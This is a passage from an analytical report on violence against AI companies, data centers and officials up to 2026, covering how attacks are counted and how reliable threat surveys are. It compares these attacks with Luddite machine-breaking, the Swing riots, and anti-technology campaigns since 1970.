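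Other incidents in Europe drew less notice. GNET (2026) reports that on the night of the Indianapolis shooting, an anarchist cell allegedly sabotaged electrical facilities near Bourges, in central France, and cut power to nearby arms factories. A few days earlier, police in Rome had detained an anarcho-primitivist, someone who wants to abandon industrial civilization. He had allegedly planned terrorist acts inspired by Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber. GNET places these cases and the Altman firebomb in an "ongoing, quiet escalation of anti-technology violence". That may be right about technology in general, but it seems to fit violence over AI less well, since anarchists have plenty of reasons to attack an arms factory that have nothing to do with AI.

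AI has also been a grievance for people whose main motive seems to be something else. Prosecutors charged five people over an alleged plot against a martial arts event at the White House on June 14, and the Miami Herald lists data centers among the group's grievances. The attackers of a mosque in San Diego complained of "AI slop", a term for low-quality material made with AI, according to AlterNet. The mosque attack still counts as violence against Muslims, whatever else the attackers disliked, but the two cases suggest that AI is becoming a common grievance among violent people.

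Threats are much more common than attacks, and many target local officials. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes officials in many parts of the United States who have received threats, and residents whom police arrested at public meetings. These threats and arrests should be counted separately, because a threat to kill a councilor is a serious crime meant to frighten, while police may arrest a resident at a meeting just for refusing to stop talking.

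Some sabotage is too mild to count as violence. Since driverless taxis appeared in San Francisco, activists have stopped them by placing traffic cones on their hoods. The cone confuses the sensors, but the car can drive on once someone removes it. Smashing or burning the car would count as violence against property.

### What surveys of online threats can measure

The most frequently cited evidence on threats comes from the Soufan Center, a New York research organization that studies political violence. It has published two surveys of online comments. *As Data Centers Proliferate, Anti-AI Resistance Has the Potential to Turn Violent* (2025) looked at discussion of new data centers and found that threats to sabotage them had "proliferated over the past year". Calls to destroy the centers before they destroyed people's livelihoods were among the most common themes, and many of the threats named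 chief executives and mentioned their wealth. The survey did not report how many threats it found or how many comments it examined.

For The Soufan Center's follow-up, *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026), researchers read some posts themselves and collected others with software. They described the number of violent comments as "small but growing", again without giving totals. Sabotage of data centers was still the most frequent threat, and some of the most menacing language concerned local decisions about where to build them. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* reports that the Soufan Center found hundreds of threatening posts, a small fraction of the whole discussion.

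A rise in the number of threats is hard to interpret without knowing how much people are discussing data centers. Suppose 100,000 posts about data centers in one year include 300 threats, and 300,000 posts the next year include 900. Threats have tripled because people are posting more about data centers, but the share of posts containing a threat is still 0.3 percent. The surveys are consistent with both this explanation and a real rise in hostility.

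The surveys also can't show how many people made the threats, since one person can write many posts, or whether any of them meant to act. Clara Broekaert, an analyst at the Soufan Center, dates the increase to early 2024. If she is right, threats had been rising for about two years before the attacks of April 2026, and for most of that time the rise was not a sign of imminent violence.

The Soufan Center warned in November 2025 that online threats might soon lead to real attacks. In April 2026, attackers targeted the homes of two men with gunfire and a firebomb. The warning was right about violence but less accurate about the form it would take. Most of the threats had been against data centers, so online threats may be a poor guide to what an attacker will target.

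### Who the targets were, and what the attackers wanted

The attacks had four kinds of target. Altman is the only executive among them, and his home was the target of both the firebomb and the later gunfire. Gibson is the only official in these cases whose home was shot at, though many others have received threats. Attacks on researchers have so far targeted their workplace, Mila. The remaining attacks were on buildings and sites, such as the one in Amsterdam.

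Local officials may become more frequent targets. Veilleux-Lepage, cited in the Soufan Center's second survey, argues that attackers will turn to them as executives improve their security, and the Soufan Center adds that this has already begun. The order of events in April does not fit that explanation well, because the shots at Gibson's house came four days before the firebomb at Altman's. A simpler explanation is that councilors live among the people their decisions anger, which would put them at risk even if executives had no guards.

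Motives are harder to sort than targets because most of the evidence is alleged.

- Fear of extinction is the alleged motive for the firebomb, and the accused man's own writings support it.
- Local harm is the likeliest motive for the Indianapolis shooting, although the note gives no reason for opposing data centers.
- Job losses are a frequent theme of online threats, but they are not the alleged motive in either of those attacks.
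- Anti-capitalism, or a wider hostility to industrial society, fits the alleged sabotage near Bourges better than any complaint specific to AI.

Most people worry about AI taking jobs, yet strikingly little of the violence has been over jobs. One possible reason is that relatively few people have lost work to AI so far, in which case the pattern may not last. Another is that people who lose a job may be occupied with other things, such as looking for a new one. There are so few cases that a single attack by a laid-off worker would change this pattern.

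Fear of extinction may look like a more important motive than it is because the victim was OpenAI's chief executive. He is an obvious target for someone who thinks AI will kill everyone, and an attack on him becomes world news. If a resident damages equipment at a data center building site over his electricity bill, even the local paper may not report it.

### Why the count is unreliable

The number of attacks depends mostly on what counts as an attack. The table starts with the narrowest definition, and each row adds cases to the rows above.

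| What to count | Cases it adds | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on people's homes with a written message against AI or data centers | Gibson shooting, Altman firebomb | 2 |
| Other attacks on AI figures, institutes and data center sites | Altman shooting, Mila, Amsterdam | 5 |
| Plots and attacks with wider motives | Bourges, Rome, the White House event, San Diego | 9 |
| Destruction of data centers for any reason | Kathmandu, the Gulf, Russia, Ukraine | More than a dozen |

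The last row contains the worst damage, but it should not count as backlash against AI. In 2025 demonstrators in Nepal, angry about corruption and unemployment, set fire to a data center in Kathmandu that was not an AI facility, disrupting internet access across the country. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centers of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall 2026) also describes attacks in the Gulf. Armies hit these buildings because the enemy depends on them. Nobody was fighting to control or forbid AI, so these conflicts are not wars over AI either. The Kathmandu fire does show that an angry crowd can do much more damage to a data center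 than a lone attacker usually can.

Moreno-Gama allegedly attacked a house and an office building within an hour, which is one incident if counted by attacker and two if counted by target. The classification of the case may also change. The U.S. Attorney said his office would treat it as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that the accused had meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

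Police use an even looser category, "anti-tech extremism." SOFX's *FBI, DHS Track 'Anti-Tech Extremism' as AI Backlash Grows* (2026) summarizes internal documents, obtained by Wired, in which federal agencies and regional intelligence centers warn of such extremism and of social unrest. Palmer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media* reports that a police-run intelligence center in Philadelphia read posts critical of data centers and concluded that extremists were "likely interested in targeting" them. That conclusion has the same weakness as the surveys of threats, because it treats what people post as evidence of what they will do. Veilleux-Lepage complained in The National that technology executives too often regard regulation as a concession to extremists. If police made a similar mistake and classed peaceful campaigners as extremists, their count of extremists would grow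 as residents formed more groups.

Researchers disagree about how to define even kinds of violence they have tracked for decades. In *Correctly Assessing U.S. Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence*, Jensen and Cooter (2025) wrote that a report on that subject had "fatal analytic flaws" that could contribute to false narratives about political violence. When an annual total is very small, including one disputed case can change a decrease into an increase.

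Press coverage can make the count of attacks too low or too high. Reporters pay more attention to famous victims, and American reporters pay more attention to American ones, so the sabotage in France got far less coverage than the firebomb in San Francisco, even though the sabotage allegedly cut power to several factories. Coverage can also create the appearance of a trend. Before April 2026, journalists had little reason to write about a broken fence at a data center site, but afterward they could report it as part of a national story.

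Other cases never reach the press. Some officials don't report threats, and companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet about sabotage. Police may record damage at a construction site as ordinary vandalism, often correctly. The missing cases are probably minor, since a shooting or a large fire is hard to hide. The count of serious attacks is therefore more reliable than the count of small ones, and nobody has a good estimate of the number of threats.

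### A cluster of scattered attacks

The attacks so far fit the "scattered attacks" row on the scale of outcomes. The suspects are not known to belong to a common organization, and the clear cases do not share a goal. The Indianapolis shooter opposed data centers, while Moreno-Gama allegedly wanted to stop AI companies from causing human extinction. The Counter Extremism Project also says that the two incidents do not establish a unified movement.

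It is hard to tell from so few attacks whether they are becoming more frequent. Four have clear dates, three in April and one in September 2026. If those were the only attacks, and each had been equally likely to fall in any month from January 2025 through November 2026, the chance that all four would fall in the last 11 of those 23 months would be (11/23)<sup>4</sup>, or about 5 percent, which suggests a real increase.

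But the calculation assumes that the attacks were independent, and the three in April may not have been. Moreno-Gama probably wasn't imitating the Indianapolis shooter, because his list of names suggests that he prepared for more than four days. The men who allegedly shot at Altman's house days after the firebomb are more likely to have been imitators. If the April attacks count as one episode, the chance that both episodes would fall in 2026 is (11/23)<sup>2</sup>, or about 23 percent, which is too high to rule out coincidence. A single overlooked attack in 2025 would further weaken the case for an increase. It is safer to call the attacks a cluster than an increase, at least until there are more cases outside April.

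The attacks are also rare compared with lawful opposition. The research firm Data Center Watch counted hundreds of local groups opposing data centers in 42 American states by the end of 2025, and the great majority of their activity is lawful. Opponents in Malaysia and Spain have likewise relied on protests and legal challenges.

Whether these attacks are the start of something larger depends only partly on how often they happen. McCabe (2026), in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, considers the attacks so far alongside the history of how new terrorist causes emerge. A cause needs people who see one another's attacks as part of the same fight, and there is a little evidence on whether such people exist. "Your Last Warning" contained a call for others to join, and the Soufan Center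 found some messages of support for its alleged author, though there were far fewer than for Luigi Mangione after the killing of the UnitedHealthcare chief. Moreno-Gama had belonged to the online forum of a group that wants to pause AI development, but the group distanced itself from him and from violence.

The April attacks and the one on Mila were only five months apart, which is too short a time for a sustained campaign. European anarchists such as the Vulkangruppe have come closest to one, but their motives are much broader than AI. If groups like these made AI their main target, they could begin a sustained campaign against it without new recruits.

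## Machine-breaking in England, 1811 to 1832

Between 1811 and 1832, two waves of machine-breaking in England went far beyond the scattered attacks that AI has provoked so far. The Luddites, textile workers in the Midlands and the north, broke stocking frames and burned mills until the government sent an army against them. In the Swing riots, farm laborers broke hundreds of threshing machines. Writers who warn of a violent backlash against AI usually have one of these episodes in mind, though the comparison is only partly apt.

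### The Luddites

The first Luddites were framework knitters in Nottinghamshire, who made stockings on frames that most of them rented. *'Engines of Mischief'* (Randall, 2006) shows that they objected less to machinery than to how hosiers, the merchants who employed them, used it. Hosiers were cutting piece rates and hiring untrained workers. Wide frames had long been used without dispute to make other goods, but some hosiers were using them to make cheap stockings cut from flat cloth and sewn up at the back.

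Early in 1811, knitters in the village of Arnold began their protest by removing wires that the frames needed to run. Griffin recounts in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* that they left the wires in local churches, to be held until the hosiers paid fair prices. When the hosiers refused, a crowd broke at least fifty frames on 11 March. The hosiers then recommended a return to the old prices, and the attacks largely stopped for the summer. They resumed in November, after trade had worsened and more hosiers had taken up wide frames. Defenders at a house in Bulwell shot one attacker dead, but the others forced their way in, smashed the wide frames and left the standard ones alone.

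Threatening letters were signed in the name of Ned Ludd, an apprentice who, according to legend, took a hammer to his frame when told to "square his needles". The knitters also thought the law was on their side. In a declaration dated 1 January, which the Marxists Internet Archive hosts as *A Luddite Manifesto in Nottinghamshire, 1812*, they claimed that a royal charter empowered them to destroy frames that made fraudulent goods.

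The usual estimate is that the Luddites broke about a thousand frames, but sources disagree about how long this took. The Victorian Web dates all the breakages to between March 1811 and February 1812, at a cost of £6,000 to £10,000, while Knitting Together's *Luddite frame breaking* spreads the same total over the years to 1817. Roberts (2017), in *Rural Luddism and the makeshift economy of the Nottinghamshire framework knitters*, found 151 reported incidents in the East Midlands during the two most intense periods, mostly in villages. He considers the records too thin to count the frames broken in each attack.

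In Yorkshire, where the attacks began in February 1812, workers objected to the machine itself. Croppers finished woolen cloth by hand with heavy shears, and the new shearing frames would make their trade unnecessary. Armed men with blackened faces raided one workshop after another. After one raid, the leader called the roll by number and marched his men away. The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* includes a workman's sworn account of a raid at Linthwaite, where the leader threatened to blow up the premises if he ever found machinery there again.

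By early April most of the small owners had lost their shearing frames or taken them down, which left the large mills as targets. William Cartwright had fortified his mill at Rawfolds and stationed soldiers inside. When a large party attacked it that month, the defenders drove them off with gunfire, mortally wounding two. Some croppers then turned on the owners. Cartwright was shot at a few days later but not hit, and before the end of April gunmen killed another mill owner, William Horsfall, as he rode home from market. The Leeds Mercury explained that his enemies had known his mill was too well defended to attack.

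In Lancashire and Cheshire, cotton weavers attacked factories that used power looms, often in daylight and during food riots. At Middleton, the defenders of one mill fatally wounded five rioters. The crowd, which observers estimated at 3,000, came back the next day and burned the owner's house. On 24 April, rioters destroyed a mill at Westhoughton that held about 170 steam looms.

In March, Parliament had made frame-breaking punishable by death. The old maximum had been fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony, and both sides in Parliament admitted that it had failed. The new penalty made witnesses even less willing to speak. Nottingham's town clerk had warned that his informers would stop work if their evidence could get a man hanged.

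The knitters also petitioned Parliament to regulate their trade. More than 10,000 people signed the petition within days in April 1812, but the House of Lords rejected the resulting bill in July.

Soldiers did more than the new law to stop the attacks. Randall cites an estimate that 35,000 regular troops and militiamen were available in the disturbed districts by May, or about one for every 300 people in England and Wales. Commanders sent spies into Luddite groups, and magistrates probably tortured suspects. Machine-breaking had largely ended by then, although raids for weapons continued and there were occasional attacks on machines for several years. In January 1813 a special court at York tried more than sixty men. It convicted three men of murdering Horsfall, and all three were hanged. One was George Mellor, a cropper who had urged his fellow workers to assassinate factory owners, according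 to the reference publisher EBSCO. The usual count of hangings at York that month is seventeen. Randall writes that historians agree the threat from the Luddites ended only then.

### The Swing riots

After the Luddites, farm laborers also attacked machines. They destroyed threshing machines in East Anglia in 1816 and 1822, and the largest wave of attacks began in Kent in 1830.

Threshing loosens grain from its husks. Laborers did it by hand through the winter, when farms had little other work, and it could provide up to half of their winter income. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, report that horse-powered threshing machines made each worker about five times as productive, and water-powered ones ten times.

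On 24 August 1830, about two dozen men destroyed a threshing machine near the village of Elham, after a group of laborers, craftsmen and small farmers warned local farmers to stop using the machines. The law allowed seven years' transportation, but the court gave the first machine-breakers four days in jail. Griffin argues that workers elsewhere took the sentence as vindication, and that it helped turn a local dispute into a much wider movement.

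More than 3,000 incidents followed in 45 counties, most of them before April 1831. Threatening letters now carried the name "Swing". Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830, so most incidents were not machine-breaking. People also burned farm property, demanded higher wages and drove out the officials who administered poor relief.

The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The government commuted most of them. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whose *Captain Swing* (1969) is the classic history, counted 19 executions and about 500 sentences of transportation.

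### How much of the rioting the machines caused

The rioters had many complaints, so the machines may have been a convenient target rather than the cause. Parishes with threshing machines might also have been poorer, or had larger farms. Caprettini and Voth tried to separate these possibilities with data on 9,674 parishes in England and Wales.

To find the machines, the researchers searched 60 regional newspapers published between 1800 and July 1830, where advertisements for farms often listed the equipment. They added machines mentioned in official surveys of agriculture, and took their list of riots from court records and newspapers. The chance of at least one riot was 26.1 percent in parishes with a machine and 13.6 percent in parishes with no known machine.

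That gap could still reflect another difference between the parishes, so they also compared parishes by soil type. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and wheat was hard to grow on heavy British clay, so farmers on clay bought fewer machines. Parishes with more and less clay were otherwise similar in population density, occupations, the share of land under cereals and, where records survive, spending on the poor. They had also seen similar amounts of unrest before 1830. If parishes with less clay had more riots in 1830, the machines were the most likely reason.

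They did have more. After adjusting for other features of the parishes, Caprettini and Voth found that a parish entirely on heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines than one with no heavy soil, and 0.218 fewer riots. Dividing the second number by the first gives the effect of one machine:

0.218 / 0.034 ≈ 6.4 additional riots

The margin of error is wide, from roughly 3 to 10 riots per machine. Comparing parishes without using the soil gave a far smaller estimate, about 0.4. The paper gives two main reasons for the difference. Farmers who feared riots avoided buying machines, which hid part of the effect, and most machines were never advertised. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had an advertisement for one.

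The figure of 6.4 can't hold everywhere. At 6.4 riots each, the roughly 600 machines in the data would have caused more than 3,800 riots, but the data record only about 3,000 from all causes. The figure may hold for the wheat-growing parishes where a machine took away most of the winter work. The method also assumes that soil affected riots only through the machines, but wheat-growing parishes might have suffered more from the poor harvest of 1830. In a working-paper version, *Rage Against the Machines*, Voth and Caprettini (2017) calculated that such a direct effect would have to account for about three-quarters of the link between soil and riots before their result stopped being statistically significant. The machines almost certainly caused some of the rioting, but how much is still unclear.

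Machines were more likely to provoke riots where laborers were poor. The link between machines and riots was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which laborers had kept animals. In the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, the link was only about a third as strong as in the other half, probably because people there could leave for other work. Caprettini and Voth (2018) also report in a policy brief, *Rage against the machines*, that the link was weaker where parishes gave more generous poor relief. These results are only suggestive, but they imply that governments can reduce unrest without stopping the machines.

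### Whether breaking machines slowed their spread

Hobsbawm thought the laborers of 1830 were the most effective machine-breakers, because threshing machines "did not return on anything like the old scale." Voth and Caprettini tested this with newspaper advertisements from eight years between 1832 and 1853. A parish 32 kilometers from a riot, the average distance, adopted 42 percent more threshing and mowing machines than a parish that had a riot. It also had a third more inventors who registered patents in the decade after the riots.

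This is weaker evidence than the soil comparison, and the 2020 article leaves it out. Farmers near the riots may have had other reasons to do without machines, such as plentiful cheap labor. Even taken at face value, the result shows only that mechanization was delayed.

Other machine-breakers won delays. Griffin reports that protests in Somerset prevented the wide use of spinning jennies, which spun many threads at once, until the late 1780s. The mill owner at Middleton gave up his power looms after the attacks of 1812. In Yorkshire the Luddites stopped the small workshops from using shearing frames but could not stop the fortified mills, and cropping had almost disappeared as a trade by 1820.

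### Why historians disagree about the Luddites

Brian Merchant, a technology journalist, argues in *Blood in the Machine* (2023) that the Luddites were skilled workers rationally defending their livelihoods. Unions were illegal, few workers could vote, and nobody regulated the factory owners who brought in the machines. Merchant sees a direct parallel between the Luddites and workers who face AI today.

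Other accounts give more weight to the crisis of those years. Britain was at war with Napoleon, and its blockade had led the United States to close its ports to British ships, which ruined the textile trade. Poor harvests in 1810 and 1811 raised food prices. The historian Malcolm Thomis saw machine-breaking as a frustrated response to the war by people with no interest in revolution. Roberts adds that in the knitting villages, enclosure and meager poor relief had taken away other ways of getting by.

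The historian E. P. Thompson thought Luddism "continually trembled on the edge of ulterior revolutionary objectives" and blamed the state for abandoning laws that had protected workers. Many officials at the time feared a revolution, but Earl Fitzwilliam told the government in July 1812 that the country was not "in that alarming state it has been supposed to be" (*Report of Luddite activity in Yorkshire, 1812*).

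The economic historian Joel Mokyr and his colleagues write that the role of workers' fear of replacement by machines in both the Luddite and Swing riots "has been greatly exaggerated." Caprettini and Voth quote the passage in their policy brief.

Most of these explanations are compatible. War and hunger help explain why the knitters revolted in 1811 rather than earlier, since few of their complaints were new, but not why the attackers at Bulwell spared the standard frames. For Swing, the soil comparison is strong evidence against Mokyr's view, because the national crisis affected parishes with and without machines. Caprettini and Voth did not run a similar test for the Luddites.

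The Luddites had little hope of lawful help, as Merchant says, but they had often sought it. In 1778 Nottingham's knitters helped elect a sympathetic member of Parliament. When Parliament then refused to regulate their wages, crowds broke about 300 frames belonging to a hosier who had testified against them. In 1809 Parliament repealed old laws that had protected woolen workers, despite mass petitions. Randall thinks the croppers turned to direct action because they had nobody left to negotiate with. This suggests that repeated failure through lawful channels may be as dangerous as having no lawful channels.

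### How well the comparison fits AI

The English machines threatened the livelihoods of large groups of people who lived close together. Farm laborers were the largest group of workers in most English counties, and threshing was their main source of winter income. Job losses from AI have so far been small and spread over many places, and low unemployment helps many of those affected find other work. But Griffin points out that the main waves of English machine-breaking all came during economic crises. If companies automated quickly during a deep recession, conditions would be much more like those in England at the time.

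The Luddites also had support from people whose jobs were safe. Neither of the men who died after the attack on Rawfolds worked in the wool trade, and the dead at Middleton included miners, a baker, a joiner and a glazier. Entire communities refused to identify the attackers. The nearest equivalent today is probably a town fighting a data center, because its residents, unlike laid-off designers in different cities, know one another and have a target nearby.

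AI is much harder to break than a stocking frame. A knitter could walk to the next village with a hammer and destroy the machine that undercut his wages. A data center is more like Cartwright's mill. Wrecking one would not destroy the models that run there, because companies can keep copies elsewhere. Opponents who realize this may give up on sabotage, but the Yorkshire croppers turned to murder when they could no longer reach the machines. The attacks on homes in April 2026 resemble that last stage, although no long campaign against data centers came before them.

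Opponents of AI have far more political power than the Luddites had. They can vote, form unions and sue, and some have already won local halts to data center construction. Most English workers could not vote even after the Reform Act of 1832, which the Swing riots may have helped to bring about. Being able to vote is a safeguard against violence, though the Nottingham election of 1778 suggests that it calms people only if they sometimes get what they want.

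The state is also stronger than it was in 1812. England had no national police force then, and a £2,000 reward fund in Nottingham failed to persuade villagers to inform. Modern police have cameras, phone records and forensic laboratories, and they caught the suspect in the firebombing of Sam Altman's home the same day. Matching the force of 1812 in proportion to population would take more than a million American soldiers, but a government with modern police would probably need far fewer.

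AI looks more dangerous than the threshing machine because it could displace workers faster. The first threshing machine dates from 1786, 44 years before the riots in Kent. In 2020, Caprettini and Voth contrasted the rapid loss of winter work to threshing machines with the gradual replacement of small groups, such as telephone operators, by newer technologies. But AI could now affect many occupations within a few years. Voth told the American Economic Association that welfare systems become more important as technology destroys more jobs. Governments would have to expand that support much faster than they usually change policy.

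### The five tests applied

Thousands of people took part in each episode, in many places, and the government needed the army to stop them. Both therefore count as mass revolts on the scale of outcomes, but neither comes close to a Butlerian Jihad.

| Test | Luddites | Swing riots |
|---|---|---|
| Mass participation | Yes, in three regions | Yes, in 45 counties |
| Organized violence over years | Partly: about a year of organized attacks, then occasional ones | No: mostly over within eight months |
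| A moral or religious ban as the aim | Mostly no | No |
| Victory | No, apart from local concessions | No, though many farmers agreed to a minimum wage |
| A ban that lasts | No | No, though machines may have spread more slowly for about two decades |

The third test is the hardest to judge for the Luddites. An informer reported that Lancashire weavers were "determined to do away with those steam looms", and the croppers wanted the same for shearing frames. But they hated these machines for taking their work and had no quarrel with machinery in general. In Nottinghamshire, a popular song promised that General Ludd's campaign would last until custom and law secured "full fashioned work at the old fashion'd price". When hosiers paid that price, the attacks on their frames usually stopped.

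Someone who attacks an AI company because he expects AI to cause human extinction wants something closer to Herbert's ban on thinking machines than to anything the Luddites asked for, and no employer could satisfy him by offering better pay. So far, though, he has almost no one fighting beside him, whereas whole villages fought alongside the English machine-breakers.

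## Violent campaigns against technologies since 1970

Unlike the English machine-breakers, violent opponents of technology since 1970 have mostly worked alone or in small groups, as the attackers of AI companies have so far. Six of their campaigns can serve as a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to a new one to help estimate how likely its possible outcomes are. Six cases can give only crude base rates (how often each outcome occurred within the class), but they roughly show how far such violence usually goes.

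### Kaczynski and the radical environmentalists

Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician, left academia in 1969 and moved to a cabin in Montana without electricity or plumbing. He believed the industrial system was beyond human control and people were unsuited to living in it. From 1978 to 1995 he sent bombs to scientists, businesspeople and others whose work enraged him. Smithsonian Magazine's *When the Unabomber Was Arrested* attributes 16 attacks to him, which killed three people and injured 23. The dead were a computer store owner, an advertising executive and a timber lobbyist, none of whom had much influence over how technology developed.

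Kaczynski had no organization or movement around him. In 1995, major newspapers published his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, after he offered to stop killing if they did. EBSCO's *Unabomber capture* recounts that his brother then grew suspicious and reported him to the FBI, which arrested him in April 1996. The bombings did not visibly slow technology, and personal computers spread across the country during his campaign. But he has influenced other extremists, and GNET calls him the ideological forefather of modern anti-technology extremism.

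Small, separate cells claimed attacks under the names Earth Liberation Front (ELF) and Animal Liberation Front (ALF). *An Overview of Bombing and Arson Attacks* (Chermak, Freilich and colleagues, 2013) counted 239 arsons and bombings by the two groups in the United States between 1995 and 2010, and no deaths. The ALF mostly attacked food plants, universities and fur companies, while the ELF preferred car dealerships and new houses, many still under construction. Attacks peaked at 28 in 2003 and fell sharply in 2006. The paper suggests that such swings depend on when particular cells are active and when police catch them. The 2006 drop fits this explanation, because in December 2005 the FBI began arresting members of a cell called the Family, which was responsible for more than 20 of the incidents.

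*Terrorist and Non-Terrorist Criminal Attacks by Radical Environmental and Animal Rights Groups* (Carson, LaFree and Dugan, 2012) documented 1,069 crimes by these activists from 1970 to 2007. It describes the attacks as "almost universally nonviolent", which must mean that the attackers rarely hurt people, since many of the crimes were arson. According to Good Authority, a political science site, 87 percent of the total were attacks on facilities, 44 were armed assaults and three were assassinations. The record in Britain was worse. *Eco-Terrorism*, a book on these movements, describes threats and assaults there against researchers, executives and their families, although both groups said that they never harmed people. The ADL, which monitors extremism, estimated that radical environmental and animal rights groups caused more than $100 million in damage over two decades. Despite these losses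 to businesses, Americans continued to eat meat and buy large cars.

### Nuclear construction in Western Europe

In 1972 the electricity company Iberduero began building a nuclear plant at Lemóniz, 20 kilometers from greater Bilbao in the Basque Country, without the required municipal license. *El abrazo del oso* (López Romo 2025) describes how opposition grew after the dictator Francisco Franco died. Newspapers reported 30,000 people at the first march in August 1976 and 150,000 at a demonstration in Bilbao in July 1977, though both figures are probably inflated.

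ETA, an armed group that wanted an independent Basque state, bombed the construction site in June 1977. By the end of 1982 it had carried out 246 attacks in its campaign against the plant, killing five people and injuring 14. The first three to die were construction workers, whom ETA said it had not meant to kill. In February 1981 it murdered the chief engineer, José María Ryan, a week after kidnapping him. In May 1982 it shot dead his successor, Ángel Pascual, in front of Pascual's son.

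In *El abrazo del oso* ("The Bear Hug"), López Romo argues that ETA smothered the movement it claimed to support. People praised ETA at 42 of the 72 demonstrations for which he found good evidence. Activists who questioned the violence were booed at meetings, and some moderates left. The Global Nonviolent Action Database also describes a split between those who moved toward ETA and those who disapproved of it. No antinuclear organization publicly condemned the killings. López Romo thinks the murders of the engineers helped drive people away from the marches, but his figures suggest the decline began earlier. A Bilbao march in April 1979 drew 60,000 people, and none of the later marches drew more than about 10,000. The workers' deaths may have put people off, or people may have grown tired after three years of marching.

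Attackers also struck elsewhere in Western Europe. *A Review of Recent Trends in International Terrorism and Nuclear Incidents Abroad* (Bass and Jenkins, 1983) listed 47 nuclear incidents outside the United States in 1980 and 1981, including 15 by ETA. In France, small groups bombed offices, factories and building sites. In January 1982 someone fired rockets at an unfinished reactor at Creys-Malville, causing little damage. West German police had recorded sabotage at eight reactors between 1977 and 1979.

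Estimates of the size of the campaign against nuclear power depend heavily on the source. De Cauwer, Barten and colleagues (2023), in *50 Years of Terrorism against the Nuclear Industry*, found only 91 attacks worldwide from 1970 to 2020, including 42 in Western Europe and 14 in Spain. They searched a large terrorism database for words such as "nuclear" and "uranium". Most of the attacks in ETA's campaign hit Iberduero's electricity network, so their descriptions may not have contained those words, and the database may have missed some attacks. Someone who used only that search to estimate a base rate would find at most 6 percent of the attacks in ETA's campaign.

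The same study found that the total number of antinuclear attacks fell from 29 in the 1970s to 19 in the 1980s, and to seven in the first decade of this century. Pilat (1982), in *Antinuclear Terrorism in the Advanced Industrial West*, had expected antinuclear terrorism to increase during the 1980s. Pilat was partly right, because attacks by specifically antinuclear groups rose slowly until 2000, while left-wing and separatist groups lost interest.

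### Computers, crops and phone masts

Between April 1980 and December 1983, a French group called CLODO attacked computer companies and government data centers, mostly around Toulouse, without killing anyone. Its name, a slang word for a tramp, was an acronym for a committee to liquidate or subvert computers. The writer Oliver Haynes counts about six successful attacks and two failures, while the translator of a communiqué by CLODO (1980) counts around a dozen. The members said they worked with computers themselves, and called the computer "the preferred tool of the dominant". Tréguer (2019), in *Résister aux sociétés de contrôle, subvertir l'informatique dominante*, places them among the early hackers, who knew the technology well and opposed how governments and companies used it.

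Police never identified CLODO's members, and nobody knows why they stopped. Haynes repeats a suggestion that the group grew out of the movement against a nuclear plant at Golfech, near Toulouse, after that movement stalled in 1981. The dates don't fit well, since CLODO's first attacks came a year earlier. CLODO had no effect on computing in France, where the telephone service was about to give millions of households free terminals for Minitel, an early online network.

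From the late 1990s, opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops destroyed experimental plots across Europe, often in daylight and in front of cameras. In 2000, a British jury acquitted 28 Greenpeace activists who had admitted cutting down GM maize in Norfolk. In France, several thousand people signed up as "volunteer reapers" from 2003. The French biologist Marcel Kuntz later counted about 80 attacks on trials run by public institutions, so the total including company trials must be higher. The campaign killed no one, and it had far more public sympathy than the ELF or CLODO because many Europeans did not want to eat GM food.

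In the spring of 2020, arsonists who wrongly blamed 5G signals for COVID-19 burned about 80 phone masts in Britain within a few months. Many of the masts carried no 5G equipment. Arsonists in several other countries did the same on a smaller scale. People also threatened telephone engineers in the street. Peaceful opponents worked mainly through local groups, online forums and petitions. The fires then became rare, and companies went on installing 5G. The British government did far more than the arsonists to delay the network when it banned new equipment from the Chinese company Huawei on security grounds in July 2020. It expected this and earlier restrictions to set 5G back by two to three years.

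### The reference class

The table counts only people whom the attackers killed. It leaves out at least four ETA members who died during the campaign against Lemóniz and a young woman whom a Spanish civil guard shot dead at a peaceful antinuclear protest in 1979.

| Case | Dates | Attacks | Deaths | Peaceful movement | How it ended | Effect on the technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaczynski | 1978–1995 | 16 | 3 | None | Arrest | None visible |
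| ELF and ALF, United States | 1995–2010 | 239 arsons and bombings | 0 | Large legal environmental and animal welfare groups | Arrests, then decline | Little |
| Nuclear construction, Western Europe | Mainly 1977–1982 | 246 by ETA, dozens by others | At least 5 | Up to 150,000 at one march | Lemóniz halted in 1982 | Helped to stop one plant |
| CLODO, France | 1980–1983 | About 8 to 12 | 0 | None of its own | Unknown | None visible |
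| GM crops, Europe | Late 1990s to 2010s | 80 on public trials, more on company trials | 0 | Wide public opposition | Few trials left to attack | Made research costlier; governments restricted planting |
| 5G masts | 2020 | About 80 in Britain, more abroad | 0 | Local groups and petitions | Faded within months | Almost none |

All six cases involved at least scattered attacks. Four became sustained campaigns by people who shared a cause. Kaczynski's attacks were also sustained, but they do not count as a fifth campaign because he acted alone. Two of the six cases involved deaths, and none grew into a mass revolt or a civil war.

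The two deadly cases have little in common. Kaczynski killed because he hated industrial society. ETA was already killing police officers, soldiers and politicians when it took up the fight against the Lemóniz nuclear plant as part of its fight for independence. In 1960 it had suggested that atomic energy could make the Basque Country self-sufficient. Kaczynski, who acted alone, is therefore the only one of the six cases in which someone killed mainly out of opposition to technology.

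### Property, people and lone attackers

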